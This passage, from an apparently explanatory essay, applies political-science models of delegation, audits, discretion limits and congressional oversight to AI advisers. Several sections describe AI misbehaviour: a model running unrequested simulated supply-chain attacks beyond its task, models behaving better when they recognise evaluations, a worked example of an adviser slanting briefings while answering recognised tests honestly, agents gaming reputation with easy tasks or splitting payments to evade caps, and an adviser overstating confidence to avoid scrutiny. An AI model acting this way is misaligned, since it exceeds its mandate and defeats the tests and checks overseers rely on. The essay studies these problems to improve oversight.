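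Better audits can make matters worse. Suppose that learning the truth is worth $100,000 to each of two committees, whichever one discovers it, and that an audit costs $24,000 and succeeds half the time. If one committee is already auditing, a second audit raises the chance of discovering the truth from 50% to 75%. That increase is worth $25,000 to the second committee, so both audit. If a better method succeeds 61% of the time at the same price, a second audit is worth only about $23,800, so only one committee audits. The chance of discovering the truth falls from 75% to 61%, and the committees' combined gain, after paying for audits, falls from $102,000 to $98,000.

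If no audit succeeds, the agency also makes less effort for two overseers than it would for one. An uninformed overseer has to reward an efficient agency for admitting that its job is easy. She can reduce this reward by demanding less effort from agencies that report a hard job, because this makes lying less attractive. Two overseers each reduce the effort they demand without considering the other, so together they reduce it too much. With convenient numbers in Gailmard's formula, an agency a quarter of the way up the range of difficulty makes 75% of the ideal effort for one uninformed overseer and 50% for two.

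This loss is slack, since everyone in the model agrees on what the project is for. An AI adviser could show slack too if the company that runs it pays for the computing and limits how much each answer uses. The auditing problem arises whatever the agent's motives, whenever checking is expensive and its results benefit people who did not pay for it.

### A company, a ministry and a parliament

An AI adviser can have at least as many principals as an agency. Suppose a company trains a system, a finance ministry buys it and writes its standing instructions, and members of parliament use it to understand tax bills. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that to say whether such a system is aligned, meaning that it acts in line with human intentions or values, we have to specify whose. It may be well aligned with the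 ministry but badly aligned with the members. LaCroix also counts people who don't build, buy or use the system but are affected by the results, in this case the taxpayers.

He distinguishes this conflict between principals from two other sources of misalignment. One is a poorly chosen objective. For example, when software predicts crime from arrest records, its predictions partly reflect where the police have patrolled. The other is that people cannot check what the system does. Fixing either problem would still leave open whose interests the system should serve.

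Some philosophers hope the parties could at least agree on a fair procedure for deciding this. LaCroix replies that such an agreement would leave the objective imperfect and the system hard to check, and that people with more expertise and information would still have more influence over the procedure. He also expects conflicts to multiply as one system serves more purposes and more people. He does not test this structural argument, but it seems likely to hold for a general-purpose model that advises on taxes in one country and schools in another.

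An adviser that only recommends would drift if its advice moved away from what the people who adopted it had agreed. Suppose the parties in parliament agreed that the system should weigh revenue and economic growth equally, and the company's next version favours growth. That resembles bureaucratic drift. If a new minister rewrites the standing instructions to favour growth, the change is closer to coalitional drift, because the system is obeying whoever now holds office.

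In either case, no law has changed. A member who distrusts the advice can ignore it, consult a different system or ask an economist without anyone's permission. In this respect, biased advice is much easier to avoid than a biased regulation.

Correcting the adviser itself is harder. The ministry would have to change the adviser's instructions, and if that did not shift the advice enough, which Park's experiments suggest may often be the case, the company would have to retrain the model. A minister who favours growth, the party whose tax plans now look better and the firms that would pay less under those plans have no reason to ask for a correction. They do not have to defend the tilt either, because the advice stays as it is if they do nothing. The company might act if enough customers complained, but a change that corrects the advice for one parliament could distort it for another. Each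 member who suspects a tilt may also wait for someone else to pay for testing the system, as Gailmard's committees do.

Once a legislature has acted on tilted advice, vetoes matter again. If the advice persuades Congress and the President to move a law from 5 to 7, and everyone later admits that the advice was wrong, a President who likes 7 can still veto the repeal. The law would then stay at 7 even if the company had repaired the system long before.

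Members who want a correction must also show that there was an agreement in the first place. Even for statutes, scholars dispute whether a legislature can have a single intention. *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, by Jorgensen and Shepsle, begins with a mock dictionary entry that defines a legislature as "a body with no head and 535 bellies". The Sierra Club could at least argue in court from a statute's text and the record of its debates. A parliament that merely subscribes to a commercial model may never have decided what balanced advice on a tax bill would look like. Members who dislike the new version could then show that the advice had changed, but not that it had broken any agreement.

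## How much discretion to grant

Because drift is hard to reverse, legislatures often try to limit it before an agency acts. The most direct of these ex ante controls is to limit discretion, the range of decisions the agent may make without asking. In 1934 Congress allowed the President to cut tariffs by up to 50% on his own authority. In 1973 it raised Social Security benefits by exactly 11%, which left officials nothing to decide. *Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) uses such laws to show how widely Congress's grants of authority vary.

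### Where to set a ceiling

In the earlier model, the committee's expected loss is 0.0100 if it lets an EPA adviser with a bias of 0.1 set the pollution limit freely. Suppose it still lets him decide but forbids any limit above 0.9.

When the state is below 0.8, this ceiling changes nothing, because he wants less than 0.9. When the state is 0.85, he wants 0.95 but has to settle for 0.9, which is closer to what the committee wants. Above 0.9, the ceiling holds him below the committee's preferred limit, but the error is at most 0.1, the same as his bias would have caused. The states below 0.8 contribute 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.0080, to the expected loss, and the rest contribute about 0.0007. The total is 0.0087, a reduction of 13%.

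The best ceiling follows from a rule that Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, state in general form: it should equal the committee's own best choice if all the committee knew was that the adviser had hit the ceiling. A ceiling *c* restrains him whenever the state is above *c* − *b*. For states between *c* − *b* and 1, the committee's best choice is the midpoint, so

*c* = ½ [(*c* − *b*) + 1], which gives *c* = 1 − *b*.

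A ceiling below this soon does more harm than good. The expected loss is back to 0.0100 at a ceiling of 0.8 and rises to 0.0153 at 0.7, because the adviser can no longer respond when the evidence supports a strict limit.

| Bias *b* | Best ceiling | Loss if he decides freely | Loss if he decides under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
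| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

With a ceiling, the committee should keep delegating until the adviser's bias reaches 0.5, rather than about 0.29. At a bias of 0.5, the ceiling is also 0.5, and the adviser always picks it. The committee would choose the same limit with no information.

This works without the committee checking the adviser's reasoning. The committee only needs to know the range of possible states and roughly how biased he is, and to be able to tell whether a limit is above 0.9. It need not know which way he leans, because it can add a floor of 0.1 without making the outcome worse. An adviser who leans towards strictness by 0.1 never wants a limit below 0.1, and one who leans the other way by the same amount never wants one above 0.9. Misjudging the size of the bias also does limited harm. If the true bias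 is 0.3, a ceiling of 0.9 still achieves about three-quarters of the improvement that the right ceiling would.

These properties are attractive in a control meant for an agent much cleverer than its principal. But the ceiling prevents only excesses, and the adviser with a bias of 0.1 still gets exactly what he wants in four states out of five.

### Allies and exceptions

Since the best ceiling is 1 − *b*, a less biased agent should get more freedom. Political scientists call this the ally principle. *Delegating to Enemies* (Gersen and Vermeule, 2012) defines it as the claim that, all else equal, principals will rationally delegate more authority to agents who share their preferences.

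Advisers often differ in more than their aims. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, reports that in Jonathan Bendor and Adam Meirowitz's models the ally principle holds if the candidates are fully informed and differ only in their aims, but fails if they differ in ability or are not fully informed. Suppose the committee could replace the biased EPA adviser with an unbiased one who can tell only which third of the scale the state lies in. Its expected loss would be 0.0093, slightly worse than with the biased adviser under a ceiling. If the unbiased adviser could tell which quarter the state lies in, the loss would be 0.0052, and the committee should choose him.

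*Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004) mainly criticizes a different assumption, made in most models, that a legislature is equally unsure of the effects of every policy it might choose. The paper finds that many standard results depend on this assumption and surprisingly few on the principal's dislike of risk. The assumption is often unrealistic, since legislators usually know roughly what the existing pollution limit does but much less about what a drastically different one would do.

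Jo adds an exception that arises inside an agency. In her model, a subordinate makes the first decision and a politically appointed boss can change it, but doing so takes time and effort. Suppose the legislature wants policy at 0, the subordinate wants 3, and the boss will not bother to correct a policy within 1 of his own preference. If the boss also wants 0, the subordinate chooses 1 and the boss leaves it in place. If the boss wants −1, the subordinate can go no higher than 0, so the legislature does better with a boss who disagrees with it. The same could happen when an official edits drafts from an AI system. If correcting a draft takes effort, small biases will remain unless the editor leans the other way.

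Choosing an agent and deciding how much discretion to give it are also separate problems. Jo describes a model by John Huber and Nolan McCarty in which a legislature facing low-capacity agencies gives more discretion to the one whose views are further from its own, even though it would rather have the closer one.

### What legislatures have done

Epstein and O'Halloran tested the ally principle on 257 important US laws from the late 1940s to 1992. For each law, they calculated the share of major provisions that gave policy-making authority to the executive, then took account of the constraints on that authority. If legislators trust an executive of their own party more, they should delegate more and constrain less when one party holds both Congress and the presidency than when government is divided. They found that Congress "delegates less and constrains more" under divided government. According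 to Jo, they also found that individual legislators were less likely to vote for delegation when the President came from the other party.

The subject of a law also mattered. Bills from the House Armed Services Committee delegated the most, while bills from the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee were among those that delegated the least. One summary of the Tax Reform Act of 1969 listed 136 major provisions, of which only three delegated substantive authority. Epstein and O'Halloran compare Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Airline safety requires technical knowledge and brings politicians mostly blame, so Congress delegates it. Tax law takes as much expertise, but members write it themselves because it lets them grant favours to particular industries.

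Congress combined delegation with limits when it set up a process for closing military bases. The Defense Department had closed no bases for 12 years after 1976, partly because members fought for the ones in their districts. In 1988 Congress gave the choice to an independent commission. The commission could recommend closing a base only if the savings would exceed the costs within six years, and neither the defence secretary nor Congress could amend its list. It recommended 86 closures, and an attempt in the House to block them failed overwhelmingly. Democrats had good reason not to leave the choice to a Republican administration. In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney proposed a list in which over 99% of the lost jobs were in Democratic districts. Part of the commission's appeal was that its preferences were harder to predict. Gersen and Vermeule argue more generally that principals sometimes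 do best with agents whose preferences are uncertain or even opposed to their own.

Evidence from the American states is less clear. In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan measured control by the detail of statutes, reasoning that a more detailed law leaves an agency less to decide. They examined state laws from 1995 and 1996 on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Because detailed laws take skill and time to write, they allowed the effect of political conflict to vary with legislators' pay, a rough measure of a legislature's capacity. They concluded that states delegated more under unified government. Jo is sceptical because this conclusion depends on the sum of two estimated effects, and Huber and Shipan did not report the correlation needed to tell whether that sum was reliable. She also cites Craig Volden's work on a welfare programme for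 families with children, which found no link between divided government and state legislatures' delegation from 1935 to 1996.

All these tests are indirect. Nobody has a good measure of what agencies want, so researchers use party control as a proxy, though an agency full of career officials may share few of its President's views. Counting provisions or measuring detail is also crude, since one vague clause may matter more than fifty precise ones. The 1970 Clean Air Act, for example, required the "best available control technology" and left the EPA to decide what "best" meant. The evidence supports the ally principle for major federal laws but is far from conclusive.

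The work on legislative capacity also suggests that the legislatures that most need to limit an agency's discretion may be the least able to do so, because writing good limits takes expertise.

### Why officials learn

So far we have assumed that the adviser knows the state from the start, but real officials have to learn their field. Gailmard and John Patty argue in *Learning While Governing* that an official will not spend years mastering a subject unless he expects to use what he learns. A legislature that tries to keep policy close to its own wishes may therefore lose the expertise it delegated to get. Epstein and O'Halloran similarly argue that Congress should not always want more oversight.

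Ball and Gao's model shows how this works. The adviser starts out not knowing the state and chooses how much effort to put into investigating it. More effort raises his chance of learning the state, and he adds effort until the burden of more effort equals the benefit to him of a better chance. With a bias of 0.1, an adviser who has learned nothing would choose a limit of 0.6, and his expected loss would be 0.083. If he learned the state and could choose freely, his loss would be zero, so learning is worth 0.083 to him. A ceiling of 0.9 reduces this value only slightly, to 0.081, while a ceiling of 0.6 halves it and a law that allows only one limit reduces it to zero.

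The committee can make learning more valuable to the adviser by banning the choice he would make if uninformed. If it bans limits between 0.5 and 0.7 and keeps the ceiling of 0.9, the value of learning is 0.090. An adviser who has not investigated must then choose 0.5 or 0.7, and a slightly wider ban at the top would push him to 0.5, the limit an uninformed committee would choose. The committee therefore loses nothing when the investigation fails, though the ban sometimes forces an informed adviser into a worse choice.

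This trick depends on the adviser's bias. An unbiased adviser and the committee would both choose 0.5 if uninformed, so banning 0.5 would hurt both. Ball and Gao show that, for a range of investigation costs, a principal does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one, which is another exception to the ally principle.

*A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* (Tai, 2013) argues that an agency can be useful even if it knows no more than Congress, because it keeps information away from politicians who would act on it too readily. For example, drug companies run their own clinical trials. If Congress reviewed them, a company could aim for evidence just good enough to persuade it, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may demand stronger evidence.

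Suppose a drug is equally likely to be good or bad. Congress values rejecting a bad drug at 6, approving a good one at 4, and any mistake at 0. Its expected value is 3 if it rejects the drug without a trial, and also 3 if it follows a trial that is right 60% of the time. That is the least accurate trial that could persuade Congress to approve the drug, so a company that does the minimum gives Congress no benefit. Now suppose the FDA decides instead, and values rejecting a bad drug at 8 and approving a good one at 2. It will approve the drug only if the trial is right at least 80% of the time. If the company just meets that standard, Congress's expected value rises to 4, even though Congress and the FDA disagree about the stakes. The company must still find the better trial worth its cost, and Tai assumes that it can withhold its findings but not fake them.

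### Limits on an AI adviser

An AI adviser does not need discretion as a reward for learning, so one of the main drawbacks of tight limits disappears. But officials have less reason to study a subject themselves if they expect the AI's recommendation to prevail. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, that people who hand routine work to AI may lose the skill to judge the results. They suggest occasionally giving people tasks that the AI would otherwise have done. Gailmard and Patty's argument implies that practice alone would not be enough, because officials must also expect their knowledge to affect the outcome.

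Most of the framework concerns AI agents that carry out tasks, often on behalf of other AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a principal should delegate a task only if she can verify the result precisely, and should break it into smaller tasks until she can. They would give untrusted agents strict limits, such as a cap on the value of each transaction, and let agents with good records work with little intervention. Permissions would cover particular operations, such as reading certain rows of a database, and in high-stakes fields would last only as long as the task. If an agent's reputation suddenly dropped, software would revoke its access.

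The transaction cap is a ceiling of the kind derived above, and it has the same advantage. A finance ministry could enforce a rule that no AI system may move more than £10,000 without approval, even without understanding why the system was trying to move the money. The rule would hold however capable the system was, provided it could not get round the software enforcing the rule. But the system could evade the cap by splitting one payment into many, unless the ministry also limited the total.

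The rule for trusted agents resembles the ally principle, but it combines skill and shared aims, which delegation theory separates. Tomašev and colleagues define trust as a belief that the agent can carry out a task in line with its explicit constraints and the principal's unstated intentions. A good record may reflect skill rather than shared aims. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could build its reputation by accepting only easy tasks, and they cite research in which models detected that they were being evaluated or tailored their behaviour to the test.

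Ability also makes the ally principle a less reliable guide. A parliament that accepted more bias from an AI adviser in return for greater knowledge would rely more on the ceiling.

A ceiling works only on a scale that the principal understands. The committee knows what a limit of 0.9 means and can tell whether the adviser has exceeded it. An adviser far more capable than the committee might achieve the same result without exceeding the limit, for example by changing where the EPA places its monitors or how it averages their readings. The law would have to limit those choices too, and legislators can do that only if they know the choices matter.

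Even a limit that everyone understands may have effects that few people notice. A congressman from Virginia had asked for the rule that base closures must pay for themselves within six years. The rule sounded thrifty, but Fort Monroe, in his area, still contained unexploded Confederate shells, and clearing them would have cancelled out the savings from closing the base for at least 25 years. The base stayed open. If a legislature asked an AI adviser to help draft the adviser's own limits, it would have to look for clauses like this one, and the adviser might know their consequences much better than the congressman did.

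Limits on discretion also do little to control advice, because they restrict what an agent may do but not what it may persuade others to do. A parliament could give an AI system read-only access to tax records, confine it to a single bill and forbid it to make recommendations. The system could still describe the gains from a tax cut in detail and mention the lost revenue only briefly without breaking these rules. The requirement to verify results would catch an invented article of the tax code or a revenue figure that contradicted the ministry's records. It would miss the uneven emphasis, because the question of how much lost revenue the growth is worth has no correct answer to check against, however the task is divided.

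Tomašev and colleagues recognise that people may approve AI suggestions without thinking, and that constant requests for approval make this worse. They propose an interface that lets routine work through but requires a written justification or manual intervention when uncertainty is higher or the situation is unexpected. This would save legislators' attention for the cases that need it, but only if someone other than the adviser told them which cases were uncertain. Otherwise, an adviser that overstated its confidence would receive less scrutiny when its advice was uncertain.

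## Inspections and outside complaints as oversight

An agency can act as it likes within the limits a legislature sets, so legislatures also check afterwards how it has used that freedom. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argues that the many scholars who thought Congress neglected this work had missed the kind of oversight Congress prefers.

They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress itself regularly inspects a sample of an agency's work for departures from its wishes. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list the methods as reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing agencies in the field and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress steps in when an affected outsider complains. It prepares for this by giving citizens and interest groups access to information, the right to challenge decisions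 in court, and help in organising. The Sierra Club's lawsuit over clean air was a complaint of this kind, although it went to a judge rather than a committee.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. A patrol spends much of its time on decisions that nobody minds, and misses some harmful ones because it covers only a sample. With alarms, the people who were harmed do the searching at their own expense, and a legislator who helps them earns their gratitude. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites a similar point by the political scientist Morris Fiorina, that routine oversight takes time and effort for little political reward. Responding to an alarm makes headlines. Congress may therefore be acting rationally when it seldom patrols, and agencies may behave well because they expect complaints if they don't.

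However, a negligent Congress would also hold few hearings. The argument shows that a legislature can be inactive and still be in control, but it is only in control if the complaints are informative and agencies change their behaviour when the legislature responds to them.

### When a complaint is worth believing

Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that complaints come from groups with a stake in an agency's decisions, so they are not necessarily credible. Lupia and McCubbins built a model to find out when a legislature can still learn from such complaints.

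Suppose the committee wants a pollution rule at 0.5 on the strictness scale used earlier, and the existing rule is at 0.2. The EPA, now run by someone who wants 0.1, proposes a new rule. The rule is so technical that the committee cannot tell how strict it will be in practice and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The committee must accept the new rule or keep the old one, and its loss is the absolute distance between the outcome and 0.5.

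Before deciding, the committee may pay for an inspection, called a patrol, that reveals how strict the new rule is. It may also hear an alarm, which is an informed outsider's claim that the new rule would be better or worse for the committee than the old one. The outsider may lie, but a third party might reveal the truth before the committee decides, and an outsider caught lying is penalized.

With no outsider and no inspection, the committee accepts the new rule because the old rule is 0.3 from the one it prefers, while an unknown rule is 0.25 away on average. The EPA can therefore propose 0.1, which is 0.4 away, and the committee will approve it even though the old rule was better for the committee. On these assumptions, an inspection benefits the committee by up to 0.04. If the burden of inspecting is greater than that, the committee will not inspect.

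Suppose making a proposal takes the EPA effort equivalent to 0.05 on the scale. The committee can infer that the new rule is not between 0.15 and 0.25, since such a small change would not be worth the effort. But its expected loss from accepting falls only to about 0.244, so it still accepts. If a proposal took effort equivalent to 0.1 or more, the EPA would not make one, because moving the rule from 0.2 to 0.1 gains it only 0.1.

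In this example, the cost is still 0.05, but there is also an outsider, such as a research institute. The committee thinks there is an 80% chance that the institute wants 0.5, as the committee does, and a 20% chance that it wants 0.1. The institute actually wants 0.1 and falsely says that the new rule is better. Lupia and McCubbins put the chance that such a message is true at about 76%, while applying Bayes' rule directly to their assumptions gives 94%. Either figure is high enough for the committee to accept the new rule, so it ends up with 0.1 again.

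Trust in the institute also makes inspection seem less worthwhile, so a mostly reliable source can discourage the checks that would expose it when it lies. An inspection was worth about 0.043 to the committee before the institute spoke, but only about 0.008 afterwards, based on the 94% figure.

A penalty for lying solves the problem in this example. Suppose a false message is discovered one time in five and then does damage worth 0.5 to the institute's reputation, for an expected penalty of 0.1. The institute gains at most 0.1 from the rule it wants, so it gains nothing overall by lying. It says "worse", and the committee keeps the old rule.

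| Situation | Outcome | Distance from the committee's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| No outsider, proposals cost nothing | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| No outsider, a proposal costs 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| No outsider, a proposal costs 0.1 or more | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A proposal costs 0.05, outsider can lie freely | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| A proposal costs 0.05, outsider faces an expected penalty of 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The committee can only accept or reject a rule, so oversight protects it from a change for the worse but never produces the rule of 0.5 that it wants.

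Lupia and McCubbins identify four conditions that help a principal learn from an outsider: shared interests, a penalty for lying, a costly action that the principal can observe, and a chance that someone will verify the message. Except in extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient, but the principal learns nothing if all four are missing.

The penalty works only if liars are sometimes caught and punished, and if the punishment hurts. Even then, it deters only lies that gain the liar less than the expected penalty, so a modest penalty doesn't stop the most rewarding lies. If the EPA and the institute both wanted 0 instead of 0.1, the institute would gain 0.2 from a successful lie and might well tell it.

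Congress can create some of these conditions. Lobbyists compete for members' limited time, so a lobbyist who misleads a member risks losing access. Rival groups have a reason to expose each other's errors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which Congress created in 1921 as the General Accounting Office, audits agencies for Congress.

Bawn thinks regulation is an easier case than the example suggests, because legislators usually know what the interest groups want. They know which way the Sierra Club and the National Coal Association lean on air quality, though they may be less sure what the current rules are achieving. She also expects such groups to hold more extreme views than either Congress or the agency, so the two groups would be biased in known and opposite directions. If each can check the other's claims, the committee may learn a great deal from them even though it has no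 reason to trust either.

### What hearings achieve

Beermann (2006), in *Congressional Administration*, argues that Congress does a great deal of oversight without any particular alarm, whereas most oversight would follow complaints if legislators relied mainly on alarms. He counts informal methods such as casework, direct communication with agencies and influence over appointments, as well as hearings and investigations. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, also concludes that Congress oversees the executive more often, and in more ways, than scholars had recognised. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Casework, for example, often begins when a constituent asks for help, so it looks more like a small alarm than a patrol.

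Elections can also prompt oversight. In *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, MacDonald and McGrath (2016) studied hearings from 1947 to 2010. As they expected, committees were busy when the President came from the other party, but committees were about as busy in the first two years after their own party won the presidency back. In those two years, each chamber held about 85 more days of oversight hearings a year than it did once one party had controlled both branches for longer. The average over the whole period was 292 days.

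MacDonald and McGrath argue that committees use these years to undo what agencies did under the previous President. The longer the other party had held the presidency, the more hearings followed. Their model predicts about 450 hearing days a year in the House after four years of opposing Presidents and more than 625 after twelve. Committees also concentrated the hearings on agencies whose outlook was close to the new majority's, which makes sense if they wanted to direct officials who would comply.

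This gives legislators a partial way around the vetoes that block new laws to correct an agency's drift. Under President Reagan, an appointee at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sharply reduced enforcement without any change in the law. When the Democrats regained the presidency in 1993, they could in principle restore enforcement without a new law. But legislators must wait for an election to make this kind of correction, and MacDonald and McGrath found no direct evidence that the hearings changed policy.

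In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein (2018) tested whether hearings change what agencies do. One of his examples shows why anecdotes cannot settle the question. After more than a hundred deaths linked to faulty Firestone tyres, Congress told the federal road-safety agency in 2000 to build a system for spotting defects and to require warning systems for underinflated tyres. The agency was slow on both, and members of Congress criticised it at a hearing in February 2002. It finished the first phase of the defect system within the year. But the tyre-pressure rule it issued that June was so weak that a court struck it down, and the agency was still working on a replacement in September 2004.

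Feinstein therefore collected 14,431 published criticisms of agencies from 1991 to 2012. Most came from inspectors general, the watchdogs attached to federal agencies. The rest came from GAO lists of management problems and from editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. He matched each criticism that led to a hearing with one that did not but that concerned the same type of problem and came from the same two-year Congress. The two criticisms in each pair were also similar in other respects, such as press attention and the political distance between the agency and Congress.

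Of the problems that received a hearing, 33.3% came up again the following year, compared with 40.9% of those that did not. That is a reduction of 18.5%, or about 47 problems a year. For the most politically charged subjects, such as new regulations and the conduct of appointees, the estimated reduction was 14.6% but not statistically significant.

The result suggests that hearings have a real but limited effect. Feinstein measured whether critics raised the same type of problem at the same agency again, which is only a rough sign of whether the agency had improved. Critics may have stopped raising a subject once Congress had taken it up. The pairs may also differ in ways he could not measure, such as how much an issue mattered to donors. On the other hand, the comparison misses agencies that corrected a problem because they feared a hearing.

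The line between patrols and alarms is also unclear in his data, because many of the alarms that reach Congress probably come from patrols by other bodies. Of 5,202 House hearings, 4,801 followed criticism published within the previous year, as responses to alarms would. But inspectors general supplied 11,970 of the criticisms, and they look for problems whether or not anyone has complained.

Feinstein also found that committees were more likely to hold hearings when their views were close to the whole chamber's. Only the full Congress can punish an agency, so a committee that prefers the agency's policy to what Congress might enact has reason not to mention problems it sees.

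### Patrols and alarms for AI

AI evaluations and audits are inspections, because testers examine a system or a company's records without waiting for a complaint. Overseers also learn about problems that other people have noticed through incident reports, user complaints and whistleblowers.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) carries out inspections of this kind. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with the company's anti-hacking filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), in 29.2% of runs the system completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs. Outside complaints could not have revealed this, because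 a simulated attack has no victims to complain.

Such patrols depend on access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both promises are voluntary, and a company that regretted its promise could try to limit what its evaluators saw. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 provides for audits starting in 2028.

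Alarms about AI can come late. OpenAI did not tell Australia about a June 2026 breach of a Medicare portal until September. Lupia and McCubbins would class this as a report from the agent's side, which is likely to be well informed but may be given reluctantly. The delay matters because an alarm limits harm only if it arrives while someone can still act.

These cases concern AI agents that take actions rather than give advice. When an agent breaks into a computer system, it may leave records, and the system's owner has a reason to look for them. Advice is harder to oversee because it is less likely to leave such records and gives people less reason to look for them.

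### Advice that leaves no victim

Suppose an AI adviser briefs a finance committee on three ways to tax companies and leaves out a fourth that would have served most taxpayers better. Neither the committee members nor the taxpayers know what is missing, and the taxpayers will never see the tax they would have paid under the fourth option. Nobody therefore has a grievance clear enough to take to a legislator, and if the economy later does poorly, there will be many other explanations.

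The people who notice errors will mainly be those with money at stake and the expertise to check. If a briefing exaggerates the case for taxing oil companies, their economists will find the mistake within days. If it exaggerates the case for exempting them, millions of people each lose a little and have no reason to read it. Even an adviser that erred equally often in both directions would then favour organised groups, because only the errors against them would be corrected. Agencies face this problem too, but their regulations at least have to be published and enforced, while a briefing to a committee may stay private.

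Lupia and McCubbins's conditions suggest a partial remedy. A committee could publish each briefing along with the instructions that produced it, so that groups with opposing interests could check it and each other. This would work best for claims that outsiders can verify, such as a revenue estimate based on public data. It would help less if the groups relied on the same AI system for their analysis. Whistleblowers could report that a company had deliberately slanted its model, but not a bias that nobody in the company had noticed.

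Because a legislature would receive few outside complaints about an AI adviser, it would need to inspect the adviser more than it inspects an agency. It could have a random sample of the briefings checked, or test the adviser on questions with known answers.

### Systems that recognise a test

Such tests are useful only if the adviser behaves the same way when it is not being tested. Officials often know when inspectors are coming and tidy up, although Lupia and McCubbins assume that an inspection reveals the truth. Still, officials cannot easily rewrite years of records, and an unannounced visit can catch them unprepared. An AI system, by contrast, may be able to recognise even an unannounced test from its content alone.

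*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that the models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they suspected a test. It also found evidence that this suspicion affected their behaviour, since the more aware they were of being evaluated, the fewer covert actions they took. A clean result may therefore partly reflect a model's ability to spot the test.

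An adviser that recognises tests could be much harder to catch. If an adviser slants one in ten of its ordinary briefings and treats tests the same way, evaluators who check 100 test briefings with perfect accuracy have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of finding nothing. If it recognises 95% of the tests and answers those honestly, it slants only one test briefing in 200, and the chance of finding nothing rises to about 61%. More tests would help only if the adviser failed to recognise some of them.

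Evaluators could instead check a random sample of the adviser's real work. This removes the artificial clues, and an adviser that could not tell which briefings would be checked would have to be honest in all of them to be sure of not being caught. But the right answer is seldom known in advance for real work, so the evaluators would have to establish it themselves, and for a difficult question about tax policy they may not be able to.

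### People who check each recommendation

Governments often rely instead on an official who reviews each recommendation before acting on it. Ben Green argues against this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and found two problems. First, people tend to defer to a system when it is wrong, and when they do overrule it, they often make the decision worse. Second, the reviewer's presence makes a faulty system look safe. Agencies and vendors can point to the official who signed off, and she may take the blame for errors she had little chance of catching.

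Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This resembles patrol oversight of the human overseers.

There is some evidence that reviewers can do better than he suggests. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who used a risk score to screen calls about possible child abuse. A technical fault sometimes showed them the wrong score. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. They could notice when a score did not fit because they had other information, including what the caller had said and the family's records. A legislator who knows about a tax bill only from the adviser has no such information to check the advice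 against.

Johann Laux accepts much of the evidence about human failings but draws a different conclusion. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He borrows safeguards from democratic theory, such as limited terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. He and Green disagree less than it appears, since both want institutions to check the people who oversee AI. Laux's safeguards would help more when a reviewer is lazy or captured than when a conscientious reviewer cannot follow the analysis.

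A parliament could test how well its staff review AI briefings by planting known errors in a sample and counting how many they catch. If staff missed invented articles of the tax code, the parliament would have good reason to stop relying on their reviews. Catching most of the planted errors would show that staff can spot the kinds of mistakes people thought to plant, but not necessarily other kinds.

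## Administrative procedure as control

A US agency issuing a regulation usually has to follow steps Congress set in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It publishes a proposal, lets anyone comment in writing, and then publishes the final rule, with a statement of its basis and purpose, at least thirty days before the rule takes effect. Asimow (1994), in *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits*, gives the usual justifications for these steps. They produce better-informed rules at a tolerable cost, they seem fair to the people the rules affect, and they give the public some influence over unelected officials.

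McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, known jointly as "McNollgast", argued in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) and a later article on the Clean Air Act that politicians choose procedures partly to keep agencies faithful to the bargain behind a law. A legislature could then control an agency without monitoring it, or even knowing what it was doing. This would suit a legislature that cannot follow its adviser's work. The three also point out that legislators often don't know which policy they will want. For example, legislators cannot say what pollution limit the evidence will support in ten years, but they do know whose interests should count when the EPA decides.

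### How procedure could steer an agency

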